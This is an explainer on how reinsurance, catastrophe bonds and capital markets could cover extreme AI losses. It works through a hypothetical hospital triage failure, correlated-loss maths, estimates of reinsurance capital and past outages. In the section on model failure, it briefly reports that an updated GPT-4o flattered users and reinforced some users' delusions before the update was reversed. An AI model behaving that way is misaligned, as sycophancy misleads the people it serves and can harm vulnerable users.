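# Reinsurance, catastrophe bonds and capital-market capacity for extreme AI losses

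## How reinsurance and catastrophe bonds work, and why extreme AI losses lack cover

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their own risk. A catastrophe bond passes that risk to investors, who put up money and earn a yearly return on it. They lose some or all of that money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers use both for losses too large for one company to hold, mainly from hurricanes and earthquakes.

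Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause losses of that size too. A defect in one widely used model might harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, or attackers might use a model to bring down part of a power grid. Either would be a tail loss, meaning a rare and extremely large one. As of December 2026, no catastrophe bond dedicated to AI appears to exist, and the ordinary insurance that would underlie such a bond is limited. Part of the reason is how a claim passes from the firm that suffers the loss to the parties that finally pay.

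### The path of a large claim

In an invented case, a hospital group uses a triage assistant, software that ranks incoming patients by urgency. The assistant runs on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which many firms build products. The assistant underrates one class of symptoms, patients are harmed, and a court orders the hospital group to pay them $40 million.

The hospital will recover little of this from the model's developer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other developers offer comparable terms. The large developers promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims for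 bodily injury. Patients never signed those terms and can try suing the developer directly, but the cap still leaves much of the cost of a faulty model with its users and their insurers.

Under its liability policy, the hospital pays the first $1 million of the loss itself, which is called the retention. Its insurer pays the other $39 million. The insurer has reinsurance for the part of any claim between $10 million and $50 million, so a reinsurer pays $29 million of that $39 million. This range of losses is called a layer. Its attachment point, where cover starts, is $10 million, and its exhaustion point, where cover ends, is $50 million.

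The reinsurer can in turn buy cover from other reinsurers, or from investors through insurance-linked securities (ILS), whose returns depend on insured losses. Catastrophe bonds are one kind of ILS.

A claim against a developer follows much the same route, sometimes passing through a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure its own risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have both reportedly explored captives. A captive can buy reinsurance, which gives the developer access to that market. But the captive itself holds the developer's own money, so CSIS is right to call it a partition of the balance sheet rather than a source of new cover.

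### Pooling, and what one shared fault does to it

Insurance works because many policyholders pay in and few claim in any one year. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only about $31 million, and the total exceeds $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. With premiums a little above $100 million and another $100 million in reserve, the insurer can provide $10 billion of cover.

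If all 1,000 policyholders instead run the same AI model, and that model has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But each year the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing the full $10 billion.

Real portfolios lie somewhere between these cases. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, ρ the correlation between any two policies and n the number of policies, then the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is

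σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Selling more policies shrinks the second term under the root towards zero but does not change the first. Even at a correlation of 0.05, the figure stays above about 22% of σ, however many policies are sold. Accumulation is the insurers' term for the build-up of policies that one event could hit together.

AI losses can be correlated because most deployments depend on a few providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance market, reports that three providers of foundation models account for more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

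In the hospital example, such losses would accumulate at the reinsurer. Suppose twenty hospital groups use the same assistant and each suffers the same $40 million award. Each group has its own insurer, and all twenty insurers buy from one reinsurer, though in practice several reinsurers would share the layer. Each insurer loses the $10 million it had planned for, and the reinsurer owes $29 million per claim, or $580 million in total. The aggregation clauses in the reinsurer's contracts determine whether the twenty claims count as one event or twenty. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to specify in writing what links AI claims into a single event before one happens.

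CSIS goes too far in concluding that traditional reinsurance pooling does not function for AI. A hurricane also hits thousands of policyholders at once, but reinsurers can cover it because they pool across unrelated disasters, such as storms in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. The same approach could work for AI if AI failures are independent of the other losses a reinsurer covers. However, a storm damages a limited area, while a faulty model update could produce claims on every continent under medical, professional, cyber and directors' policies within the same week. Modellers can use a century of storm records to estimate how many insured houses a storm will hit, but they have no comparable record for AI failures.

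### How a catastrophe bond works

Hurricane Andrew led to the first catastrophe bonds. It struck the southern United States in 1992, caused over $26 billion of damage and bankrupted eleven insurance companies, according to Lea Reitmeier's explainer for the London School of Economics. Insurers raised prices and sold less cover in coastal areas just as households wanted more. The industry sought outside capital, and the first bonds spread one reinsurer's risk across many investors.

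Before any of this happened, the reinsurer with the twenty hospitals judged that it could survive a $500 million loss from a single AI failure but wanted protection above that. It decided to sponsor a $100 million bond that covers losses between $500 million and $600 million. The sponsor is the party that buys protection through a bond.

The sponsor first arranges for a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company whose only business is this bond. The SPV signs a contract with the sponsor that works much like reinsurance, and it sells $100 million of notes to investors such as pension funds and specialist ILS funds. It holds the proceeds in a trust account as collateral, usually in very safe short-term assets such as government bills.

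For the life of the bond, often three years, the sponsor pays the SPV a spread, which the SPV passes to investors along with the collateral's earnings. On a $100 million bond with a spread of 8% and collateral that yields 4%, investors receive $12 million a year, of which the sponsor pays $8 million. If modellers estimate that investors will lose an average of 2% of the principal a year, the bond's expected loss is 2% and its multiple (spread divided by expected loss) is 4.

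The trigger is the contractual test that decides whether and how much the bond pays. In this example it is the sponsor's own loss from one event. Other bonds use a parametric trigger, which is a measurement such as wind speed or air pressure. This is quicker to check, but the payout may not match the sponsor's loss. After Hurricane Beryl struck the Caribbean in July 2024, Jamaica's bond paid nothing because air pressure in the covered areas had not fallen to the agreed level.

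The bond covers the sponsor's losses above $500 million, with a maximum payout of $100 million.

| Sponsor's loss from the event | Bond pays the sponsor | Investors get back | Sponsor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million | nothing | $100 million | $450 million |
| $580 million | $80 million | $20 million | $500 million |
| $750 million | $100 million | nothing | $650 million |

The middle row shows the case of the twenty hospitals. If no event causes losses of $500 million or more before the bond matures, investors get their full principal back and keep the spread.

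The cash behind a catastrophe bond is already in a trust account, so the sponsor need not worry that its cover will fail in the same disaster. This advantage over a reinsurance contract matters a great deal for AI. However, every dollar of cover from a bond ties up a dollar of investors' money, whereas a reinsurer can promise more than it holds because it does not expect all its promises to fall due together.

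### The cover that exists now

A sponsor can transfer only the risk it has taken on. Insurers have taken on most of their AI risk unintentionally.

Silent AI cover is AI risk in policies that neither name it nor exclude it. For example, a malpractice policy written in 2021 has no clause about triage software, but if the hospital is liable, the insurer will probably have to pay. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk is silent. The exact figure is unreliable because hardly anyone records exposure that policies don't mention, but very likely most of the exposure is silent. Trout and colleagues also place most of it in existing cyber, professional and general liability policies.

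Underwriters know little about the AI risks they insure. According to CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London market in 2025 and conceded that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, because insurers collect so little information about how their clients use AI. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Buyers are no better informed. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers for a report first published in October 2025. More than 60% of medium-to-large firms believed their current policies already covered generative AI.

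Many of them may soon be wrong. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published templates for excluding generative AI. Its exclusion for commercial general liability, the basic policy against claims for injury and damage, took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, by CSIS's count. *The Information* reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could leave the policyholder without cover.

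A filing gives an insurer the right to exclude AI losses, but the insurer may never use that right. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so. However, Lucas (2026) found in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and most clients had yet to check theirs. Some brokers object. John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

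The filings are much better evidence of the retreat than the grid that CSIS emphasizes, which the Geneva Association adapted from Aon. The grid sets 14 AI perils against eight lines of corporate insurance, and 90 of its 112 cells show an exclusion. But Aon's analysis dates from 2023, before the wave of filings, and most of the exclusions are for combinations nobody would expect a policy to cover, such as a product recall under an employment policy.

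Exclusions also change who might one day need a catastrophe bond. They reduce the accumulated exposure that insurers and reinsurers hold, and leave the losses with hospitals, banks and software firms that cannot buy reinsurance directly.

There is, however, a small market in affirmative cover, meaning policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were specialising in particular perils: declining model accuracy, false outputs and deepfake fraud. The comparison is based on what insurers advertise, which the paper treats as an upper bound on what their policies cover.

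Available AI cover is small compared with the several billion dollars of property insurance a large company can buy. Specialist limits reach at most about $25 million to $50 million per insured, according to CSIS. The best public figure for an AI developer is still from October 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors came to $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

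In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The filing also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for the $1.5 billion settlement and that the company had given uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. The settlement is stronger evidence because insurance fell short in an ordinary legal dispute, which was far less severe than a catastrophe.

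### Whether AI risk is insurable

Insurers assess new risks against a standard list of nine criteria, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Finding for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses that arise by chance | Hard to tell chance from systematic error |
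| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can pay | **Fails**: faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss amount | A typical claim of manageable size | **Fails**: single incidents can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Little data now, enough likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Sight of what the client knows | **Fails**: insurers struggle to verify how clients manage AI |
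| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the risk and that clients can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer them |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may reduce acceptance |
| Legal permissibility | Settled law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

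Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) name the three failures in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the association's own summary of the study. CSIS's list of key judgments replaces average loss with loss frequency, though its later discussion matches the original. The difference matters because the association expects the shortage of loss events to resolve with time, but does not say the same about the size of the losses.

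The Geneva Association describes these ratings as subjective and open to debate, and it had everyday business use in mind more than disasters. The evidence on average loss also mixes different kinds of loss. CSIS illustrates it with a range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and attributes the whole range to AI that confidently generates false content. But the settlement concerned pirated books, and another CSIS example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud. An insurer that covered one of these perils at a time would face a narrower spread of claims.

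An unlimited maximum loss is the obstacle to insurance most relevant to a catastrophe, and the one a bond can remove for its investors. Investors in the $100 million bond can lose no more than $100 million, whatever the AI does. Leung and colleagues suggest judging every proposed structure by which obstacle to insurance it removes. The bond does not make the likelihood of a loss any easier to estimate, and somebody else must still bear any damage above $600 million.

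The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that "silent" policies, which neither expressly include nor exclude AI, already cover AI liability, and that the market for policies written expressly for AI will grow from a very small base as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey also want courts to address AI liability one category at a time, so that problems with defamation claims, for example, don't have to disrupt the market for bodily injury cover.

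This is persuasive for everyday claims. Insurers have absorbed new kinds of liability before, and more than 90% of the firms in the Geneva Association's survey said they wanted cover for generative AI. But the reliance on silent cover looks weaker after a year in which dozens of insurers filed to remove it, including from general liability policies, which cover bodily injury. The cyber insurance market, the precedent for AI cover, also took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can repeat it by starting small and waiting for claims data, because the length of task that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, and the data would describe a different technology by the time they arrived.

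None of this covers the largest losses, and even a thriving market might not. Trout and colleagues expect AI policies with limits in the billions to be achievable by 2030 if the industry builds shared data, standards and models. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that outcome.) Yet they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider, the event that struck the twenty hospitals. For societal-scale losses, they look to a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability laws and government backstops.

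## Counting the capital that could pay

Reinsurance capital is the money that backs all the risks reinsurers cover. The broker Aon put it at a record $800 billion in mid-2026, according to *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). The sponsor of an AI bond needs to know the market's capacity, which is the amount of cover that capital providers will sell for one kind of risk. For AI, capacity is probably below 2% of reinsurance capital.

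### What the totals contain

About $655 billion of Aon's figure is traditional capital, mostly the shareholders' funds of reinsurance companies. The other $144.5 billion is alternative capital, which outside investors supply through catastrophe bonds and other insurance-linked securities. Catastrophe bonds make up a little under half of the alternative capital. In *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026* (2026), Artemis, a trade publication that keeps a directory of the bonds, counted $65.6 billion outstanding at the end of June.

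The bonds are therefore part of alternative capital, which is part of the total. Adding the three figures would give just over $1 trillion and overstate the capital by $210 billion. The rating agency AM Best (2026) likewise counts the bonds as part of a larger market. It put insurance-linked securities at $120 billion at the end of 2025, including $57 billion in property catastrophe bonds, or about half.

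The bond market has grown a little since June. Sponsors usually issue few bonds during the hurricane season, but the $948 million they issued in the third quarter was above average for the time of year (Evans 2026, *Catastrophe bond market keeps record pace after above-average Q3*). By late November, Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* page listed $67.6 billion outstanding and $22 billion issued so far in 2026. SCOR Investment Partners, a fund manager, expects the market to pass $70 billion soon (Willard 2026, *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*).

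### Why the published totals disagree

Gallagher Re, another broker, put reinsurance capital at nearly $688 billion in mid-2026, about $112 billion less than Aon's figure for the same date. Insurance Business's *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) describes Aon's measure as broader and not directly comparable.

Gallagher Re's own estimates of reinsurance capital at the end of 2025 differ by $190 billion. It projected $838 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher sees January 2026 renewals tilt toward cedants on pricing and structure*, but a few months later Gallagher Re (2026) reported $648 billion. No disaster in between caused losses large enough to explain the difference. A joint estimate by AM Best and the broker Guy Carpenter, which Reinsurance News (2026) reported, is close to Gallagher Re's newer figures.

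| Estimate | Date | Total | Traditional | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher Re, earlier projection | End of 2025 | $838bn | $710bn | $128bn |
| Gallagher Re, later result | End of 2025 | $648bn | $513bn | $135bn |
| Aon | End of 2025 | $785bn | $649bn | $136bn |
| Gallagher Re | Mid-2026 | $688bn | $541bn | $147bn |
| Aon | Mid-2026 | $800bn | $655bn | $144.5bn |
| AM Best and Guy Carpenter, projection | End of 2026 | $705bn | $575bn | $130bn |

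Almost all the disagreement between the estimates is about traditional capital rather than alternative capital. Gallagher Re appears to have changed how it measures traditional capital. It described the $648 billion as growth of 11%, which implies about $584 billion at the end of 2024. But *Total reinsurance capital reached new high of $769bn in 2024* (Gallin, 2025) records that the broker's earlier report gave $769 billion for that date, so the broker must have lowered its figures for past years too.

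The most likely explanation is a narrower definition of capital dedicated to reinsurance. Many large groups sell insurance and reinsurance from one balance sheet, so an analyst has to decide how much of it to include, and Aon probably includes more.

### Why capital is not capacity

A hypothetical reinsurer with $10 billion of capital uses that same capital to back hurricane cover in Florida, earthquake cover in Japan and liability cover for American trucking firms. If it also sold AI cover and cyber cover, the same $10 billion would have to back those too, and a single AI failure could trigger both. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) forecasts that the reinsurance market will remain the main absorber of accumulated cyber risk.

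Regulators and rating agencies limit how much risk a reinsurer can take on with its capital. The European Union's Solvency II rules require enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years. S&P's strictest test requires enough to cover losses in all but one of 10,000 modelled outcomes (a 99.99% confidence level). At the end of 2025, the 20 reinsurers in S&P's benchmark group, which include Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's, together held 11% more capital than this test requires.

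For the invented reinsurer, that surplus is about $1 billion. If the rest of the industry resembles S&P's group, the surplus on Gallagher Re's $541 billion of traditional capital is roughly $50 billion to $60 billion. The remaining capital also exists to pay claims, but a reinsurer that draws on it risks a downgrade. Clients want a financially strong reinsurer because liability claims may take a decade to settle.

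The surplus also has to cover other risks, so a prudent board will not expose all of it to one, and boards set a maximum loss for each peril. These limits are mostly private, but S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* gives a good indication of their size. It compares each reinsurer's capital with its modelled natural catastrophe losses in a year so bad it should occur once in 250 years. In 2026 those losses average 21% of capital across these reinsurers, but the figure varies widely between companies.

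The hypothetical reinsurer would thus accept a loss of about $2.1 billion from all the hurricanes, earthquakes and floods of a terrible year. That figure is net of retrocession (reinsurance for reinsurers), through which the group passes on about half of its exposure to such years. Reinsurers know natural catastrophes better than other perils and earn much of their income from covering them. Few boards would allow anything like 21% for a peril without a loss record.

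Alternative capital faces a simpler restriction. Money in the trust account of a Florida hurricane bond can pay only for Florida hurricanes until the bond matures. Investors in an AI bond therefore have to use new money or money just repaid from older bonds.

Reinsurers also return spare capital to shareholders rather than hold it for a new use. S&P's group returned more than $20 billion in 2025 through dividends and share buybacks. In Gallagher Re's wider sample, shareholder payouts were 51% of net earnings, up from 46% a year earlier, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026).

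### What a peak year of natural catastrophes would take

Any AI loss would draw on the same capital as the disasters that reinsurers already cover. In Swiss Re's peak-year scenario, natural catastrophes cause $320 billion of insured losses, about three times the $107 billion in 2025.

Reinsurers would pay only a fraction of the $320 billion. Primary insurers, which sell policies to households and firms, pay all losses below the attachment points in their reinsurance contracts, and reinsurers raised those points sharply in 2023. Reinsurers' average share of insured catastrophe losses then fell from about 20% to 12%, according to S&P Global. Guy Carpenter put the share at 11% for 2025 alone, Asia Insurance Post reported.

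| Share that reinsurers pay | Basis | Amount out of $320 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Guy Carpenter's estimate for 2025 | $35 billion |
| 12% | Average since 2023 | $38 billion |
| 20% | Average before 2023 | $64 billion |
| 22% | Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 | $70 billion |

The higher shares are the better guide to a peak year because the recent averages come from years with many medium-sized storms, whose costs mostly stayed below the attachment points. The costs of a great hurricane would far exceed those points. The Los Angeles fires show the effect on a smaller scale. S&P's group bore about 22% of that loss, but only 13.5% of the losses for the whole year.

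S&P estimates that its group could absorb $73 billion of losses in 2026 before losing any capital. This is roughly the group's expected pre-tax profit of $51 billion plus the $21.5 billion it has budgeted for catastrophes. Even at a 22% share, the group's losses in the peak year would be within that buffer, but by only about $3 billion. S&P concludes that the sector could withstand industry losses above $300 billion and still pass the 99.99% test.

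Reinsurers could therefore pay for Swiss Re's peak year mostly out of one year's income. But if an AI catastrophe struck in the same year, nearly all of their share of the AI losses would come out of capital. That share could also be much higher than 22%. In the twenty-hospital example, the reinsurer owed $29 million of every $40 million claim, because large liability awards quickly exceed what the primary insurer keeps.

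### How little goes to new perils

Catastrophe bonds give the clearest record of what investors have financed. Sponsors issued $25.6 billion of them in 2025, nearly all under Rule 144A, an American securities rule that lets issuers sell bonds to large institutions without registering them for public sale. Just over $1.1 billion of the Rule 144A bonds covered risks other than natural catastrophes, including cyber and terrorism, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in 2025*. That is about 4% of the total.

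The amount for other perils was up 64% on the year before, but the whole market grew by 45%, so their share rose only from 3.8% to 4.3%. That share then seems to have fallen. In the first half of 2026, Rule 144A issuance came to almost $17.7 billion, of which almost $17.3 billion was natural catastrophe bonds. The rest came to around $400 million, down from around $600 million in the first half of 2025.

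Private deals add only a little capital, since all the private bonds of 2025 together came to well under $1 billion. One deal in early 2026 covers cloud outages (Artemis, 2026).

The amount outstanding matters more to a sponsor than one year's issuance, because it measures how much such risk investors hold at once. Artemis counted $60.7 billion of Rule 144A bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, of which $57 billion covered natural catastrophes and $3.7 billion covered all other perils. These figures include only completed deals, so they don't show whether investors refused the other perils or too few sponsors offered them.

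### From total capital to an AI limit

The figures so far allow a rough estimate of how much the market might pay for one extreme AI event. The estimate takes four steps, and the last two rely on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

1. Start with traditional capital of $541 billion, Gallagher Re's figure for mid-2026.
2. Take 21% of it, on the assumption that S&P's ratio for 20 reinsurers holds for the industry. This gives $114 billion, roughly what reinsurers are prepared to lose to natural catastrophes in a 1-in-250-year outcome.
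3. Assume that reinsurers would risk 5% as much on AI. In the bond market, all perils other than natural catastrophes together attract about 6.5% as much money as natural catastrophes do. AI would be only one of them, so 5% is fairly generous.
4. Add $1 billion of AI catastrophe bonds. This is generous as well, since it is close to what sponsors issued in 2025 for all those other perils combined.

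| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk as a share of natural catastrophe risk (assumed) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Reinsurers' AI limit | $2.3bn | $5.7bn | $11.4bn |
| AI catastrophe bonds (assumed) | $0.2bn | $1.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Total | $2.5bn | $6.7bn | $13.4bn |
| Share of Gallagher Re's $688bn | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The brokers' disagreement hardly affects the result. Using Aon's figure for traditional capital raises the middle total from $6.7 billion to $7.9 billion. Varying the assumption in step 3 changes the total by several times as much, and that assumption has the least evidence behind it.

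By the same arithmetic, the invented reinsurer with $10 billion of capital would accept a maximum AI loss of $105 million. A reinsurer willing to lose $500 million to one AI failure, like the bond sponsor in the hospital example, would need about $48 billion of capital or a board willing to risk an unusually large share of it.

Even the middle total may overstate the capital available for new cover, because reinsurers already carry silent AI risk through the policies they reinsure. A reinsurer's board that counted this exposure properly might find that the company had used up much of its AI limit before selling any AI policies.

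### Whether insurability or capital is the constraint

Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026), a study by the reinsurer's research arm, explains the limits on cover differently: "The defining challenge is not the availability of capital, but insurability." Insurability here means whether an insurer can measure a risk, spread it, cap the worst loss and charge a workable price.

The study covers physical infrastructure such as power grids, chip factories and data centres. It uses "AI infrastructure" to mean the buildings and hardware that run AI models, and does not cover harm done by the models themselves. The closest it comes to such harm is listing an outage at an AI provider among the events that could produce claims from many policyholders around the world.

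For physical assets, the claim is well supported. Capital grew by 11% in 2025 while demand grew by about 1.4%, according to *Reinsurers face pricing pressure after capital climbs to $648 billion* (Bolivar, 2026). Prices for property catastrophe cover fell by 10% to 20% in January 2026 for buyers without recent losses, whereas a shortage of capital would have pushed prices up. Gallagher Re told reporters in September that the market's main problem had become deploying its capital. Some of this abundance is luck, since 2026 brought the quietest Atlantic hurricane season since 1983, and one very bad year could end it.

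The claim also seems right for everyday harm from AI models. More than 60 American insurers filed to exclude AI in the same year that reinsurers had more money than they could use, so a shortage of money can't be the reason. The industry's surplus of $50 billion to $60 billion is also about ten times the $5.7 billion that reinsurers would put at risk in the middle case of the worked estimate. That figure is low because of the assumed 5%, which represents how little reinsurers trust their knowledge of the risk.

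Swiss Re's optimism about insuring data centres is harder to apply to AI models. Its study calls the largest commercial risks "fundamentally insurable through private-market solutions", and Swiss Re has a commercial interest in that view because it expects data centres to generate $91 billion in premiums by 2030. A data centre campus can cost $50 billion to replace, but an engineer can inspect it, estimate how much one fire could destroy, and recommend more distance between the buildings. The replacement cost also caps the physical damage. Losses from a model that thousands of firms use have no equivalent cap, apart from the limits that insurers write into their policies.

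The study's own history of insurability is also a reason for caution. It lists six earlier risks that strained the market, and the maximum possible loss was part of the problem in four of them. Engineering standards and better risk management were enough for offshore energy, and higher prices and exclusions helped insurers through the liability crisis of the 1980s. Nuclear power and terrorism, the two risks most like an AI catastrophe, ended up with government backstops.

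For the extreme losses that an AI catastrophe bond would cover, capital matters more than Swiss Re's claim suggests. Suppose a reinsurer has a risk budget of $100 million for AI. Without a credible model of how AI failures spread, it has to assume one failure could hit every policy at once, so it sells $100 million of cover. A trusted model might show that even a 1-in-250-year failure would hit only a quarter of those policies. The reinsurer could then sell $400 million of cover with the same capital. More clients would get insurance, but the reinsurer would still plan to lose only $100 million in that failure. It would have to raise its risk budget to pay more for a single event.

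Reinsurers' capital limits how far their AI budgets could rise. If they came to trust their knowledge of AI as much as their knowledge of hurricanes, and gave it the same 21% of capital, they would put about $114 billion at risk. Their surplus is about half that amount, and the AI cover would come on top of their natural catastrophe cover. Beyond that point they would need more capital, however insurable AI had become.

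## Estimating AI catastrophe losses and comparing them with the capital

Loss estimates for a possible AI catastrophe range from a few billion dollars to tens of trillions, and nearly all come from scenarios about something other than AI. Most measure lost economic output, of which insurers would pay only a small part, so comparing them directly with the $800 billion of reinsurance capital overstates what insurers and reinsurers could owe.

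### Economic, recoverable and insured loss

Economic loss is the total cost of an event to everyone it harms. Legally recoverable loss is the part victims can make somebody else pay. Insured loss is the amount insurers owe under their policies.

The twenty hospital groups show how far the three can differ. Each owes its patients $40 million for the triage assistant's errors, or $800 million in all. Suppose the full cost to patients, their families and their employers is $3 billion. Most of this is never claimed in court, because many patients don't learn that software contributed to their injury and others miss the deadline for suing.

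Suppose also that five of the groups have policies that exclude AI losses. The insurers of the other fifteen pay $39 million each. The five uninsured groups can raise only $15 million each before they go bankrupt, so lawyers would call them judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as one reason firms take too little care, since they will never pay for the worst harm they do.

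| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Economic loss | $3,000 million |
| Legally recoverable loss | $800 million |
| What patients actually receive | $675 million |
| Insured loss | $585 million |
| Reinsurer's part of the insured loss | $435 million |
| Payment from the catastrophe bond | nothing |

The reinsurer pays $29 million on each of the fifteen covered claims, or $435 million in total. This is below the $500 million at which its bond starts to pay, so the bond's investors lose nothing in a $3 billion disaster. Without the five exclusions, the bond would have paid $80 million.

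Insured loss can also exceed recoverable loss, because firms buy cover for their own damage as well as for claims against them. NotPetya, a malware outbreak that began in Ukraine in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide, and the victims had no realistic prospect of collecting from the attackers. *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), cites an estimate that insurers have covered about $3 billion of the damage. It also notes that most losses from such attacks have led to claims under property policies, which were not designed for cyber risk.

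### What insurers covered in past technology failures

The closest real event to the failure of a widely used AI model is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security firm, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and shops. Later that month, Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies had lost $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover 10% to 20% of this, because large companies had high retentions and their policy limits were low compared with the losses.

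The insured share was probably lower for the whole economy. Trout and colleagues put American losses in the tens of billions, and smaller firms are much less likely to have cover. Currat and colleagues quote a Swiss Re estimate that 60% to 70% of large companies in North America and Europe buy cyber insurance, compared with 10% to 20% of small and medium ones.

| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
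|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10bn worldwide | $3bn | Up to 30% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4bn, Fortune 500 only | $0.5bn to $1.1bn | 10% to 20% |
| Amazon Web Services outage, 2025 | $500m to $650m, US companies only | $38m to $581m | Too uncertain to say |

The highest estimate of insured loss from the Amazon outage is fifteen times the lowest, even though both were made after the outage. Loss estimates for events that have not happened deserve even less trust.

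Insurance covers only about 1% of the economic loss from cyber incidents overall, according to Currat and colleagues. That share depends on estimates of global cyber losses, which range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. Global cyber premiums are about $15.3 billion, or 1.5% of the lower figure and 0.15% of the higher one. A reasonable guess is therefore that insurance would cover between 1% and 30% of the losses from an AI catastrophe, and wider use of AI exclusions would push the share towards the bottom of that range.

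### Failure of a widely used model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one mistake can reach thousands of businesses through software they bought from different vendors. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more agreeable. The new version flattered people and reinforced some users' delusions, and OpenAI reversed the update a week later. Withdrawing a model abruptly can also do harm, because the firms that rely on it must switch to one they may not have tested.

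Concentration adds less outage risk than one might expect from the 80% figure, because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup ready with a second provider. But a backup helps only if somebody notices the failure. As Trout and colleagues point out, a faulty agent often appears to work normally while it produces plausible wrong answers. The triage assistant in the hospital example never stopped working, so no backup would have taken over.

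An outage would mainly affect cyber policies, many of which cover income lost when a supplier's systems fail. Wrong answers could lead to claims under medical malpractice, professional liability, technology liability or directors' policies. Leung and colleagues show that which policy applies depends largely on how the parties describe the loss. For example, an invented legal citation looks like professional negligence, while a poisoned document that misleads a model looks like a cyber intrusion. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) also warns that such losses do not fit neatly within traditional insurance boundaries. Disputes over which policy applies can last years, and meanwhile a reinsurer may not know whether its losses have reached a bond's attachment point.

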